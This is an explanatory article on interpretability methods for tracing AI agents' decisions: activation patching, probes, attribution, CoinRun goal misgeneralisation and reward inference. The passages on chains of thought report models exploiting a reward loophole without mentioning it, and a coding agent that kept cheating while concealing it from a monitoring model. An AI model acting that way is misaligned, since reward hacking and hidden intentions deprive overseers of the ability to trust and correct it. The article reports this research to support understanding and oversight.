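# Tracing an AI agent's decisions from input to action inside its neural network

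## What does it mean to trace an agent's decision?

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. A program that plays a video game is an agent because each move changes the next screen. So is a coding assistant that opens files, runs commands and reads the results. In modern agents, a neural network chooses the actions. The network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by training, so no programmer wrote the rule for picking one action over another. But anyone who has the weights can record the numbers computed between observation and action, and can also change those numbers and run the rest of the calculation. Tracing a decision means using these records and changes to work out how the input affected the computation and how the computation produced the choice.

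Tracing an agent's decisions is part of a field called interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) compares the field's recent shift towards studying the inside of networks to psychology's shift from behaviourism, which recorded only what subjects did, to cognitive neuroscience. A complete recording of a network is feasible, while no neuroscientist has ever had one of a brain, but the recording consists of a great many unlabelled numbers. Labelling them would be worth the work if internal tracing explains choices that a record of inputs and outputs cannot, which still needs testing.

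### The loop and the policy

The idea of an agent is older than language models. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, credit an agent with five operations (perception, upkeep of state, decision, action, adaptation to feedback) and exclude fixed scripts, which carry on regardless of what happens around them. In the notation of Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, one turn of the loop at time t runs as follows:

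- The agent receives an observation oₜ and encodes it in a form its network can process: xₜ = enc(oₜ).
- It updates its memory of the run so far: hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).
- Its policy π, the rule that turns what the agent has observed into a choice of action, picks one: aₜ = π(hₜ, xₜ).
- The environment moves from state Eₜ to Eₜ₊₁ = f(Eₜ, aₜ) and yields a new observation oₜ₊₁.

The full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one run is a trajectory.

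Suppose an office worker asks an agent which day the office closes in December. The agent has access to a folder containing a file named holidays.txt, and it also has a web-search tool. It searches the web. The observation is the question, the history contains the agent's instructions and the list of files, and the action is the search. The environment returns a page of results about other offices, which becomes the next observation.

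The formula includes history because an agent that has already searched twice without success may well open the file on its third attempt, even though the question is the same. Many agents also choose their actions at random according to a set of probabilities, in which case π(a | hₜ, xₜ), the probability of action a, describes the policy better. Since a single run shows only one draw from those probabilities, a trace should explain why a search was likely.

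### From numbers in to an action out

A network accepts only numbers. For a game-playing agent these may be the brightness of each pixel or the contents of each square on a board. For a language model they stand for tokens, the words and word fragments into which a program has cut the text. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old; the values at some layer for a given input are its activations. At the end comes one logit, a raw score, for every possible output. A standard function, the softmax, converts logits z into probabilities:

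pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only differences between logits matter in this formula. If "search the web" scores 5, "open the file" scores 4 and every other option scores far lower, the search gets about 2.7 times the probability of the file, or about 73 per cent against 27. In arithmetic terms, a preference is a gap between scores, and tracing means trying to find out what produced that gap.

Most large language models have an architecture called the transformer, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe in a form suited to this kind of inquiry. A lookup table first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position: the running vector that every layer reads from and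 adds to. If r₀ is the starting vector and Fᵢ the computation of layer i, then

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + Fᵢ(rᵢ₋₁)

so that after n layers the stream holds r₀ plus the sum of everything the layers have added. A final step, the unembedding, turns the vector at the last position into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, an investigator can ask how much a particular layer's contribution raised the score of a particular token. (A rescaling step before the unembedding complicates the bookkeeping a little.)

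Each transformer block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between positions. It contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. To update one position, the head compares that position's query with the keys at its own and all earlier positions, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using these weights, applies a final linear transformation, and adds the result to the stream. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, gives the usual formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. In the office example, a head at the last position of the prompt could bring in information from the file name or from the description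 of the search tool.

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It expands the stream's vector into a larger set of units, typically four times as many as the vector has entries, applies a nonlinear function, then compresses the result and adds it back to the stream. Naseem reports that some research suggests these layers store facts. They have also been harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues developed their account on toy transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, and they call this omission a major weakness. GPT-3, a large model by 2021 standards, has 96 layers. Their description of the architecture still applies to a model of that size, but such a model is harder to interpret than the toy versions.

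### A model inside a program

A language model on its own only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding program that supplies prompts, tools and memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. The tools include a shell, through which the model can print the contents of a file, and a web search, so a real agent faces the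 choice in the office example.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) points out that the model's weights stay fixed during use and that it keeps no memory from one conversation to the next. Whatever an agent carries over from earlier steps has to come back in through the prompt. This makes tracing easier because the history hₜ is largely text that an investigator can save and replay, although replaying it need not produce the same action when the model samples its tokens at random. One exception is Codex, which replaces a conversation that grows too long with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted.

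The division of labour also means that the cause of a choice may lie outside the network. The harness determines which observations reach the model and which actions it may take. If the harness in the office example never put the list of files into the prompt, reading the prompt will explain the web search faster than studying activations.

If the prompt is in order, the next difficulty is identifying which computation made the decision. A language model runs through all its layers once for every token it generates. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning (a chain of thought) before it calls the search tool, it makes 500 passes through the network before the call, and each pass produces a token that becomes input to the next. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn of conversation. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured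 the token use of eight models on 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, mostly because the same growing context went back into the model at every round. On average, the most expensive run on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as much. Aghzal and colleagues argue that an agent's commitment to a plan may build up gradually over many steps, with no single step where an investigator could locate it.

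Some decisions are made at a single token. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, in a mode where it answers without first writing out its reasoning. In this mode, the reply begins with a special marker exactly when the model calls a tool, so whether it calls one depends on the logits at one position in one pass. The choice in the office example would come slightly later, at the tokens that name the tool, because a web search and a file command both begin with the same marker.

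### Four kinds of evidence about one choice

Bereska and Gavves sort the ways of studying a network into behavioural (watching what the agent does), attributional (scoring the parts of its input), concept-based (reading its internal states) and mechanistic (testing which internal states cause the action). Behavioural methods give black-box evidence, which comes only from inputs and outputs. Concept-based and mechanistic methods give white-box evidence, which also draws on the network's internals. Attributional methods can give either kind, because some need the internals and others need only outputs.

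Watching an agent's behaviour shows what it does and under which conditions. An investigator can ask the agent the office question fifty times, reword it, rename the file or take away the search tool, and might find that the agent searches whenever a question mentions a date. Such tests work on any agent, including those whose weights a company keeps secret. But the agent could show the same pattern either because its network never picked up the file name or because its network picked it up and treated the file as out of date.

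Input attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output, in this case the agent's search. The word "December" and the description of the search tool might account for most of the score, and the file name for almost none of it. That would narrow down which words mattered, but it wouldn't show what the network computed from them.

Researchers read a network's activations to find out what information it holds when it makes a choice. They can do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a chosen property from activations. If a probe can detect from activations at the last position of the prompt that the folder contains a relevant file, it is much less plausible that the network missed the file. But a network may encode a fact without using it. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the causal gap, and Naseem's survey lists the lack of any causal guarantee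 as the main limitation of probes.

Causal tests address that gap by changing an internal state and checking whether the action changes with it. In the office example, activation patching would mean copying activations from a run in which the agent opened the file into the run in which it searched, then checking whether it now opens the file. Gong and colleagues did something similar with pairs of coding prompts that differ in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss". The model called a tool for one prompt in each pair and answered in text for the other. Copying one vector of activations, at the last position in layer 24, from the prompt that led to a tool call into its partner made the tool-call marker the top prediction in every held-out pair. A direction computed from those coding prompts, once rescaled, also switched tool calls on and off in 100 pairs of prompts about web search.

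The result is unusually clean, partly because the researchers kept only pairs in which the verb flipped the choice. In longer multi-turn runs, with contexts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, subtracting the same direction suppressed only 36.7 per cent of tool calls, compared with 1.5 per cent for a random direction of equal size.

Van Duijn and colleagues consider a claim about a model well supported when the model's behaviour is robust, the relevant variable is present in its activations, and that variable causally affects what the model does. Few claims about agents meet this standard so far. Their overview of research on five cognitive capacities, from language understanding to self-knowledge, lists no causal evidence on any of them for language-model agents studied in interaction.

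### Predicting a choice and explaining it

Predicting an agent's decision means saying in advance what it will do, while explaining the decision means identifying what produced it and therefore what would have changed it. It is possible to do either without the other. If the agent searched the web in 48 of 50 runs, someone could use that count to predict the next run very well without knowing why the agent searches. Conversely, someone might understand in detail how the network arrived at a probability of one half for searching, yet predict the next run no better than chance.

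Explaining how a model reaches its decisions is useful when conditions change. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut. Their outputs on familiar inputs won't show the difference, but the models may diverge on unfamiliar inputs, and an account of the mechanism should indicate where. For this reason, Lee and colleagues require claims about a network's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

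They also show how an internal reading can mislead. Imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. Suppose one of its units is active whenever it chooses a masculine word in Spanish. The unit might represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from that data can show which. To find out, researchers need a sentence where only one of the two applies, such as one about a female doctor. So looking inside a model does not by itself remove the ambiguity that comes with studying its behaviour.

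Researchers rarely test their account of a model by predicting its outputs on unfamiliar inputs, according to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). The study used a large set of small transformers that all scored perfectly on familiar data but behaved differently on unfamiliar data. The task was to predict their behaviour on unfamiliar data from their internal activity on familiar inputs, where their answers were all correct and so could not be used to tell them apart. In one version of the experiment, disabling parts of a network (ablation) left its behaviour on unfamiliar data unchanged. A pattern of internal activity can evidently accompany a rule across many models without carrying it out, and such a pattern may help predict a model's behaviour without explaining it.

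In the office example, suppose a trace suggests that the network registered holidays.txt and treated it as out of date. This is a real explanation only if it makes predictions that could fail. Altering that internal state should make the agent open the file, and so should a prompt mentioning that someone updated the file this morning. But the test with the new prompt needs no access to the network, and a patient experimenter with only inputs and outputs might have thought of it unaided. In that case, tracing would have saved time, which is useful, but it would not have explained a choice that studying behaviour could not.

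## What can behaviour alone establish about a decision?

What behaviour can establish about an agent's decision depends on which inputs the agent has been observed on. Someone with only the logs of past runs has a fixed set of input-output pairs. Someone who can run the agent can also choose new inputs, such as the office question with the file renamed. The most that behaviour could ever supply is the complete input-output function, which gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, for every input it could receive. Claims that behaviour "cannot show" something about an agent are often true of logs but false of experiments, so it matters which of these three kinds of evidence a claim is about.

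### Records, chosen inputs and the complete function

Take an agent in a corridor that has to go left or right. Let x₁ be the side the coin is on and x₂ the side the exit is on, with +1 for right and −1 for left. The agent computes a score, which is the logit for going right minus the logit for going left. In every recorded run the coin lay beside the exit, so x₁ and x₂ were always equal. Here are three rules that might produce the score:

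| Coin x₁ | Exit x₂ | In the records? | 2x₁ | 2x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The first rule follows the coin, the second follows the exit and the third weighs both. A score of 2 means that the agent goes right with probability 0.88, so all three rules predict the same mixture of moves in the recorded cases. More records of the same cases would not distinguish the rules, since each would repeat one of the first two rows. But in a new layout with the coin on the right and the exit on the left, the rules give probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.5 for going right. In twenty runs, they predict about 18, 2 and 10 moves to the right.

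Another rule could match the first three rows and differ on the fourth. Because this agent has only four possible inputs, the experimenter can test the fourth input too and then know the complete function.

Even knowing a machine's output for every possible input can leave open how it computes that output. Suppose a machine receives two bits, x and y, each 0 or 1. It might compute |x − y| or x + y − 2xy. Both formulas give 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. The first subtracts and drops the sign, while the second uses the product xy, which the first never calculates. Setting that product to zero inside the second machine while both bits are 1 would change its output from 0 to 2. The difference doesn't matter for predicting what the machine does with two bits, but it would matter if a developer later let the machine accept fractions,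 because for two halves the first formula gives 0 and the second gives ½.

Real agents have too many possible inputs for anyone to determine the complete function from input to action by testing each one. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹²⁰. Investigators therefore test a modest number of chosen inputs and make assumptions about the rest.

### An agent that ran past the coin

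The corridor is a simplified version of a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that actions leading to reward become more likely. The agents played CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, sees the screen as pixels, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

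The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The trained agent generally ignored it and competently made its way to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what was rewarded in training. Nobody could have found the problem in the training records, since going right and going to the coin earned the same reward there. Training on more levels does not help if the coin never moves. The standard agent in *CoinRun* (2023) misgeneralised after training on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

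A little variation of the right kind did help. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels, and a share of just 2 per cent greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. These experiments provide causal evidence about where the habit came from without examining the inside of a network.

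Moving the coin didn't show whether the agent's goal was to go right or to reach the end wall, because the two coincide in an ordinary level. So Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, which favours "go right". They also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it less often, even when no training level had a randomly placed coin, so it is slightly too strong to say that they ignore the coin.

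The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. Anyone who treated the critic's estimate as the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop there. In this case, observing the agent in a well-chosen level was a better guide to its next move than the critic's estimate.

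### Different machines with the same behaviour

The CoinRun researchers could always have tested another level. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied what such tests can establish about machines with finitely many internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, each state has an output, and the experimenter sees only the inputs and outputs. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, although a further experiment would distinguish the two. For instance, an agent might behave normally until it receives a particular sequence of fifty inputs, and testers who never tried that sequence would see nothing unusual.

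If the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states and knows that the machine can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment identifies the machine, except for differences that never show in its outputs. The two formulas for bits differ in this way.

Moore also described a machine whose starting state cannot always be determined by experimenting on a single copy, because the first input may destroy evidence that a different first input would have revealed. An experimenter who has several copies in the same state can try each input on a fresh one. For a language-model agent, a saved prompt can serve as such a copy.

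In the 1981 philosophy paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that differences in processing can matter even when they never show in behaviour, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He imagines programmers who list every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is finite, because a person can type only so much in an hour. When an interrogator types a sentence, a simple machine finds the listed conversations that begin that way, picks one and types its next line. The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

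Block would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychological mechanisms were quite different from ours, and his argument excludes only certain kinds of processing. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processes.

The argument also applies to decisions, whichever side is right about intelligence. The machine made a certain pun because a programmer had written it down as the reply to the preceding sentences. That explanation would be false of a system that composed the pun on the spot, even if the two systems would respond identically to every possible remark. From the complete mapping of inputs to responses, we can learn what a system would have done if the input had been different, but not what it would have done if something inside it had been different.

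The example matters less in practice because the table would be too large to build. If an interrogator had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of thirty turns, the table would need 10⁹⁰ branches, more than any physical device could store. A network that responds sensibly to conversations nobody anticipated must therefore use a more compact method than looking up its replies. This rules out a complete lookup table without any tracing, but many compact methods remain possible.

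### What was the agent after?

People usually explain a choice by what the chooser wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning does this formally by inferring a reward function, a numerical score for states and actions, from observed behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model an agent as a reward R and a planner p that turns rewards into policies, so that p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy π, which is the best possible behavioural evidence, and show that every reward function still fits, because it can be paired with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward.

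For an agent that always goes right, at least three explanations work:

- It gets reward for going right and its planner picks the best action.
- It gets reward for going left and its planner picks the worst action.
- It is indifferent to everything and its planner always goes right.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of reward and planner. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to that length, so the explanation that an agent competently seeks something is about as simple as the explanation that it incompetently avoids it. Strange pairs like the third explanation are among the simplest. They also argue qualitatively, but do not prove, that the explanation a sensible person would choose is more complex than these. They wrote about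 inferring human preferences, but the formal result holds for any agent of unknown rationality. They propose building in assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what stays ambiguous about an agent's reward even if those assumptions hold, the observer knows how the agent plans, and data is unlimited. One harmless ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Over an endless run, the discounted additions cancel in sequence and leave only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The total reward of every run from that state shifts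 by the same amount, so the best choices stay the same.

Two rewards can also fit the same behaviour in one environment but favour different behaviour in another. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either state has the same average as a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, so behaviour in this environment cannot distinguish them. If the environment changes so that B always follows, the action yields 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the new environment has different transitions, a reward inferred in the old one may be essentially unconstrained. Their result assumes that rewards can depend on the next state.

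Observing the agent in several environments reduces this second kind of ambiguity, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. It does not remove the ambiguity between reward and planner, because an agent that tries to avoid coins but plans badly can look like a competent coin-seeker in every environment. A developer may know the reward used in training, but that doesn't establish what the agent learned to pursue, since the CoinRun agents earned reward only for coins and learned to go right.

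In practice, behaviour can sometimes support claims about an agent's goals. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of a trajectory, that it came from an agent pursuing some reward or from a fixed policy with no aim. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was pursuing a reward when it reliably went to the goal's old location. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The calculation needs a list of candidate goals with prior probabilities, and it quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

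### Recovering a world model from behaviour

The results on rewards concern what behaviour leaves open, but behaviour can also reveal an agent's world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can set goals for a sufficiently capable agent can work out this model from its actions, without seeing its weights or activations. By a world model they mean an approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s.

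Their procedure has the agent choose between two bets. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often a jump from a certain ledge lands on the platform, and the true probability is 0.7. The investigator sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. It can press left and then make ten jumps of which at most k land, or press right and then make ten jumps of which more than k land. A capable agent presses whichever button gives it the better chance. When k is 6, the chance of at most six landings is 0.35, so it presses right. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it presses left. The investigator can infer from this switch that the true probability is about 0.7, and can estimate it more precisely by setting goals with more jumps.

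The general guarantee for an estimate P̂ is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the longest sequence of subgoals that the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate, so that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent that never falls short, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent with δ at 0.5 can still reveal a good model if it can handle long enough goals.

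The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must see the full state, choose deterministically, and meet the competence bound on every goal the procedure uses. Richens and colleagues tested agents that did not meet the bound on every goal, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals at every length tested, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state.

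The procedure does not work for every agent. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for what happens immediately after its first action, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The procedure also needs an agent that adopts the goals it is given. The CoinRun agent accepts no goals, and although a language-model agent accepts instructions, whether it is really pursuing them may be what we are trying to find out.

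For agents that do qualify, this seriously challenges the claim that only internals reveal what an agent has learned. Probes need a researcher to supply labels and can leave it unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or in the probe. The procedure avoids both problems, though it can miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly, which a probe might find. By default, it recovers how the environment really works. Recovering the agent's own beliefs requires assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally given those beliefs.

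The theorem doesn't explain why an agent made a particular choice. Richens and colleagues say it proves that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for example in planning. The procedure uses only the policy, so a giant lookup table like Block's would yield the same world model as a planning agent with the same policy.

In *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, Nicoletti and Celani (2026) try to reconstruct the decision process itself by fitting a model to sequences of observations and actions, without prior knowledge of the agent's mechanism or environment. They assume that a small set of discrete internal states takes in sensory information and determines the actions. The method recovered the behaviour of synthetic agents exactly, even on non-trivial tasks. Very few states were enough to accurately reproduce the behaviour of rats accumulating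 evidence and mice deciding under uncertainty. An investigator can read such a model directly, unlike a raw recording of activations. But a model can reproduce behaviour exactly and still get the mechanism wrong, as the two formulas for bits show, and a model with a few states may summarise a system that works quite differently. Examining the inside of the system can also fail to rule out rival explanations.

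### What the agent writes about its reasons

Many language-model agents write a chain of thought before they act, which the CoinRun agents could not do. The office agent might, for example, write that holidays.txt looks out of date and then search the web. The same network produces both this apparent reason and the tool call, so the chain of thought is another output whose accuracy needs testing. It is also input to the steps that follow, so it can influence the action as well as describe it.

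Researchers can vary a model's input to test whether its chain of thought reports what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a loophole earned reward for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of six environments their chains of thought mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

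Both models date from early 2025, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. The method is likely to remain useful after the percentages are out of date. Comparing outputs can reveal a reason missing from the model's explanation without access to activations, but it cannot show how the hint led to the answer.

An incomplete chain of thought can still help reveal misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to look for cheating by a coding agent in training. The second model caught far more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the agent whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After too much of this training, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing about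 it in its reasoning.

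## Which parts of the input moved the decision?

The experiments with hints showed that a chain of thought can omit the input that changed a model's answer. Input attribution scores the parts of the input directly, without relying on the model's account. The investigator first has to pick a single number to explain. For an agent, this is usually the logit of the action it took, that action's log probability, or the gap between the logits of two actions. In the office example, the word "December" might raise the logits for searching the web and for opening the file by the same amount. It would then get a high score for the search logit but a score of zero for the gap.

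### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂z/∂xᵢ, where z is the action's logit and xᵢ is one number in the input. It measures how fast the logit would change if xᵢ changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every number in the input. If the logit were 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradients would be 3 and 0.5 for any input. But networks are not linear, so a gradient describes only the effect of small changes around the input where it was computed.

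Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the problem with a function of one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. So f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0 because a small change in x doesn't change the output, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0. A game agent's logit for jumping might level off in the same way once an enemy is close enough, and the gradient would then attribute none of the jump to the enemy.

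Occlusion, also called perturbation, replaces part of the input and measures how the output changes. Replacing x = 2 with 0 lowers f from 1 to 0, so x scores 1. This needs no access to the network's internals, but it takes one run for every part tested. It also gives misleading scores when inputs are redundant. If either of two sentences in a prompt is enough to make an agent search the web, deleting just one of them changes nothing, so both score zero.

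Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline, such as a black image, represents the absence of any input. With a baseline of 0 in the example above, the path is 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all the inputs sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

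Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to a network, we start at the baseline and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the output. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes over every possible order of switching. These values also satisfy completeness. Lundberg and Lee introduced a widely used version, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They used results from game theory to show that only one set of additive scores has certain desirable properties. Averaging over every order is impractical for large inputs, because n inputs have n! orders and even a small image has thousands of pixels. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes ways to approximate the values, including sampling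 combinations of inputs and fitting a weighted linear regression.

The four methods can disagree even on very simple functions. Consider min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3:

| Method | x in 1 − ReLU(1 − x), at x = 2 | x₁ in min(x₁, x₂) | x₂ in min(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion (set to 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
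| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The output of min(x₁, x₂) is 1. Occlusion credits each input with the full 1, because removing either one brings the output to 0. Integrated gradients credit only x₁, because it is the smaller input all along the path. Shapley values split the credit between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring their own result to the Shapley one seems "somewhat subjective".

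*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that disagreements often come from choices the user never sees. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The baseline is one of these hidden choices. Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between an input and its baseline value, so any input that equals its baseline value scores zero. With a black baseline, a black enemy on a game screen would get no credit for the agent's jump, even if the network used those pixels to decide.

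### Heat maps for Atari players

Researchers who study game agents often display attribution scores as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the screen. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch of the current frame at a time. They scored each patch by how much the blur changed the logits z of all the actions:

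S = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

Here, I is the sequence of frames so far, and I′ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame. The method uses a blur because covering the patch with a grey square would add new edges and colours to the picture.

The score combines changes in the logits of all the actions, so a bright patch affects the logits but does not necessarily favour the action the agent took. It even counts a change that raises every logit equally, which leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) describe a similar ambiguity in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. It arises in agents that estimate a value for each action, because those estimates combine how good the situation is with how good the action is.

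One of the agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained won over 95 per cent of its games of Pong, often with a shot that its computer opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. But while the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game is deterministic, and that nobody could have discovered this by observing behaviour alone. The evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because the network has a memory and they blurred only the latest frame. The ball may have scored low because the memory already held its path. If their explanation is right, the shot should also fail against a slightly different opponent, but they did not test this.

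Their experiment with planted clues is more convincing, because they knew the right answer in advance. They added pixels at the top of the screen to encode the move a strong player would probably make, and trained agents to imitate that player. Control agents got random pixels instead. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. They also showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout. The share of students who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5 per cent to 58.1 per cent after they saw the maps.

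So the maps revealed something that recordings of play did not. However, a perturbation map is also made by changing inputs and recording outputs. Anyone able to edit the screen could have scrambled the added pixels and watched the agent's play collapse. The map removed the need to guess which pixels to scramble.

Other researchers drew bolder conclusions from such maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three such explanations, using versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score. The altered screens were still valid states of the game, unlike blurred frames.

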